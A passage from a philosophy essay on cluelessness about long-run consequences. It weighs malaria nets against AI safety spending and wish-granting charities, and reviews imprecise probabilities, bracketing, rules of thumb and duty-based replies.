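Nobody knows whether *d* is positive or negative. If it could be anything from −10⁻¹⁴ to 10⁻¹⁴, the total lies between a loss of 9 lives and a gain of 11. The nets do more harm than good if they lower the probability by more than one in a quadrillion.

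On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, spending the same $4,500 on AI safety would change the probability of extinction by 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹. If buying nets raised that probability by even 1/45,000 as much, the harm would cancel the nets' benefit. Anyone who thinks money can affect the future that much can hardly be sure that the side effects of nets are smaller than this threshold.

People who think the future is very hard to influence can still justify near-term work. On the cautious assumption in Tarsney's model, even $4,500 aimed directly at human survival would change its probability by only 9 × 10⁻¹⁷. If the side effects of nets can't be larger than that, the total stays between 0.91 and 1.09 lives, and the nets are worth buying. This calculation leaves out any effect nets may have on how well later people live. But it shows that the objection that our long-run effects are tiny or soon fade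 doesn't undermine near-term work, which is threatened only by the claim that those effects are large and nobody knows their direction.

Greaves considers the Bayesian reply that a donor should settle on a credence and act on it. If the donor's best estimate of *d* is 10⁻¹⁶, the nets save 1.1 lives in expectation. If it is −2 × 10⁻¹⁵, the expected result is the loss of one life. This method always gives an answer, but the answer depends on an estimate of *d* that nobody can defend.

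Mogensen instead uses a range of probabilities to compare donating to nets with donating to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. An average wish costs about $7,500, while GiveWell estimated in 2018 that saving a young child's life with nets costs about $4,500. Mogensen applies a rule that forbids an option only if another is better at *every* probability in the range. Since the unknown effects could make either donation better, someone who wants only to do the most good may choose either.

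He leaves open whether this challenge can be answered, but argues that we lack a convincing theory of choice that gives the far future serious weight, accounts for how little we know about it, and still ranks causes as effective altruists usually do. His own rule is also flawed, because with three or more options it can permit one that isn't best under any probability in the range. A stricter rule, which permits only options that are best under at least one probability in the range, avoids this but would still let the donor choose either nets or wishes.

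### Measured benefits and later corrections

Chugg prefers GiveWell's estimates because they use collected data and because GiveWell can improve them if other studies disagree. Such data support the 1 in the formula above, but not any value of *d*. According to Greaves, the standard calculation for nets counts only the deaths of children under five. To defend that calculation as a guide to what is best overall, Chugg needs a reason to ignore all unmeasured effects.

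A better reply in his essay is that every solution creates new problems, which people then work on. Painkillers led to an opioid epidemic, for example, and cars led to crashes. If nets eventually caused overcrowding, people could respond to that too. A donor therefore doesn't have to foresee everything, as long as society can still notice and correct its mistakes.

This is a good reason to expect many of the bad side effects of nets to be limited. It is also a forecast that future people will find solutions, made by someone who thinks we can't know what they will discover. It also makes extinction especially important, because nobody would be left to correct it.

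Masrani can say that probabilities only have to serve a purpose. If a donor's purpose is to reduce malaria deaths over the next five years, trial data are enough and *d* doesn't matter. This answers the charge, but only because the donor has stopped asking what does the most good overall. Another donor could choose to reduce the risk of extinction over the next ten years, and Masrani would need another argument to show that this purpose is worse.

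### Rules of thumb

In a 2020 paper on heuristics for clueless agents, David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen distinguish between choosing the best option and deciding in a reasonable way. A simple rule that ignores most long-run effects can be a reasonable way to decide even if those effects matter most.

Another critic, in an essay also called *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, gives an example from investing. An investor may believe that Indian shares will outperform all others, but would probably earn more by holding a diverse portfolio than by acting on that belief. The critic argues that donors should likewise prefer projects whose success or failure they can see over projects supported only by a speculative calculation.

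Investors can compare the two strategies using long records of returns. Nobody has a record of how people who ignored the far future affected it, so we can't tell in the same way whether ignoring it works. The reply is strongest for everyday decisions, where estimating *d* would take more effort than the decision deserves, and weaker for a foundation with a billion dollars to spend, which has time to think harder. The rule still allows some work on extinction, since the essay supports well-founded projects to reduce existential risk and rejects only the highly speculative ones.

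### Setting aside what nobody knows

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes that we base decisions on the consequences we are not clueless about and set aside, or "bracket," the rest. In its example, a donation can either provide bed nets, worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, or grant a wish, worth 1 to a sick child. Later generations gain 50 if natural resources last and lose 100 if they run out. Since nobody knows which donation is better for later generations, the rule sets aside the effects on them and favors the nets because 10 is more than 1.

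The example seems to contain a mistake. The paper gives resources a 30% chance of running out after a wish and a 30% to 80% chance after a donation of nets. Nets are then never better for later generations and usually worse, so there is no uncertainty about the direction, and by the paper's definitions bracketing gives no verdict. A range of 10% to 80% gives the intended result.

In a simple version of the rule, we compare the options for one person at a time and leave out everyone for whom the better option is unclear. This can lead to a plainly bad choice. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit of benefit and gives 10 to either Bob or Carl, depending on an event of unknown probability. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of the two men would have got nothing under A. Whatever happens, B produces 20 in total and A only 11. But we can't tell which option is better for Bob or which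 is better for Carl, so under the simple version we leave out both men and choose A because it is better for Ann.

Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer to look for the largest groups for which one option is clearly better in total. Here the largest such group is all three people, so the rule selects B. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) still defends the version that considers each person separately.

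Looking at groups has problems too. The rule can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because it may set different people aside in each comparison. Kollin and colleagues add a rule for sequences of choices that stops anyone from exploiting this, but they aren't confident it is the best one. They also have trouble saying whose benefits to compare, since a donation changes which people will be born. They suggest comparing regions of space and time instead, although a donation helps or harms people, not regions.

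Another problem is that the rule can ignore people alive today. If foreign donations might either weaken or strengthen a country's health service, the rule ignores everyone who depends on that service but still counts the child sleeping under a bed net. That is harder to accept than ignoring people a thousand years from now.

### Extinction within decades

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours near-term work over longtermism. But extinction within the next few decades would kill people alive now, so preventing it can also count as near-term work.

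Whether bracketing supports this work depends on how sure we are that the work helps. Suppose again that $4,500 spent on nets saves one child, and that we count only people alive now. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that AI safety work costs $12,000 per life saved, and Todd's imply $1,200. The same $4,500 spent on AI safety would then save about 0.4 lives by the first estimate and about 4 by the second.

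| Present lives that $4,500 of AI safety work might save, in expectation | What bracketing recommends |
|---|---|
| Between 2 and 4 | AI safety |
| Between 0.4 and 4 | No verdict |
| Between −0.4 and 4 | Malaria nets |

If AI safety work certainly saves at least two lives, it is better for everyone now alive taken together. If it saves between 0.4 and 4 lives, it is better for everybody except the child, while nets are better for the child together with up to a quarter of everybody else. Enlarging either group further makes it unclear which option is better for that group, so the rule doesn't determine which to choose. If the work might also do harm, we no longer know whether it is good for anyone other than the child, and nets are the better choice under the rule.

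A slight chance of harm can therefore change what the rule recommends. The rule recommends nets if the lower bound is just below zero but gives no verdict if it is just above zero, even though the evidence in the two cases may be almost the same.

Kollin and colleagues cite several ways that efforts to reduce such risks might backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. Research meant to prevent pandemics could help somebody make a biological weapon, and warnings about catastrophe could give ideas to people who want to cause one. These harms could occur within decades, so they count against such projects even if only people alive today matter, though not equally against every project. A country might turn technology for deflecting asteroids into a weapon, but a survey that only tracks asteroids can't redirect one. Bracketing supports work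 to prevent extinction when people know that it lowers the risk and by roughly how much, which is hard to show for AI safety.

### Duties to people who need help

Kühberger was right to pull a drowning boy out of the river, and hardly anyone would say he was wrong because of who the boy turned out to be. One explanation is that people have duties that don't depend on the total consequences of their actions. Lenman treats cluelessness as a problem for consequentialists in particular, and a non-consequentialist can say that we should help people in danger whatever happens centuries later.

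A duty to help explains why the rescue was right better than a calculation does. But Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so ignorance of them remains a problem. The duty also doesn't determine how to divide a health budget, and it gives less reason to prefer nets to wishes, since both help sick or endangered children. Donors who rely on it may have to give up the claim that nets do the most good for the money.

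Duties can favour work on AI risk as well as near-term charities. If companies have a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of death without their consent, then anyone who thinks AI poses such a risk can object to AI companies' conduct without having to estimate how many people will live in the future.

### Clueless about both

Anthony DiGiovanni, who helped propose bracketing, argues that our evidence about the future is too poor to show which actions do more good overall. *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, which invites essays in reply, notes that nobody has yet published a definitive answer to him. If he is right, a sceptic has no basis for telling a longtermist that buying malaria nets would do more good overall.

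This conclusion is consistent, but it applies to far more than charity. Concern for total consequences would no longer favour handing out intact bed nets over torn ones, unless the difference in their long-run effects were clear. Most people would sooner doubt one of the premises. Those who accept the conclusion can still prefer intact nets for another reason, such as a duty or bracketing. Greaves notes that similar doubts already lead some people to give less than they otherwise would, or nothing.

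The premise most open to doubt concerns the width of the range of reasonable probabilities. Greaves and MacAskill, quoted by Kollin and colleagues, don't think any reasonable probability implies that work on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100, counting future people. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified. They argue that the range has to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of yet, and that there is no principled way to decide how likely those are. Their argument resembles Deutsch's complaint that we can't list the possible outcomes for civilisation. It supports a wide range more strongly for the next million years than for the next ten, but it doesn't show how wide either range should be.

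The table compares the objections by what else they would rule out.

| Objection | What else it would rule out | Whether its holders can avoid this |
|---|---|---|
| An event without precedent has no probability | Probabilities for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and new reactor designs | Only by accepting estimates built from parts, which AI forecasters can also use |
| Estimates for AI are less reliable than others | Only policies that rest on equally weak estimates | Yes, if they apply the same standard to every risk |
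| Nobody can give probabilities to what depends on future knowledge | Most plans that run for decades, including plans to control malaria | Partly, by keeping to short periods, but Hubinger's forecast covers only ten years |
| The expected value of the future is undefined | Expected values for all acts, including buying nets | Yes, by limiting which outcomes they count, but people who work on extinction can do the same |
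| Only measured effects should guide spending | Preventing nuclear war, and any policy that nobody can test in a trial | Only by accepting some judgement in place of data |
| Long-run effects are tiny or soon fade | No near-term work, including work to prevent people now alive from dying in an extinction | Yes |
| Long-run effects are large, but nobody knows their direction | Malaria nets and almost every other choice | Yes, by bracketing or by appealing to duties, but both can also support some work on extinction |
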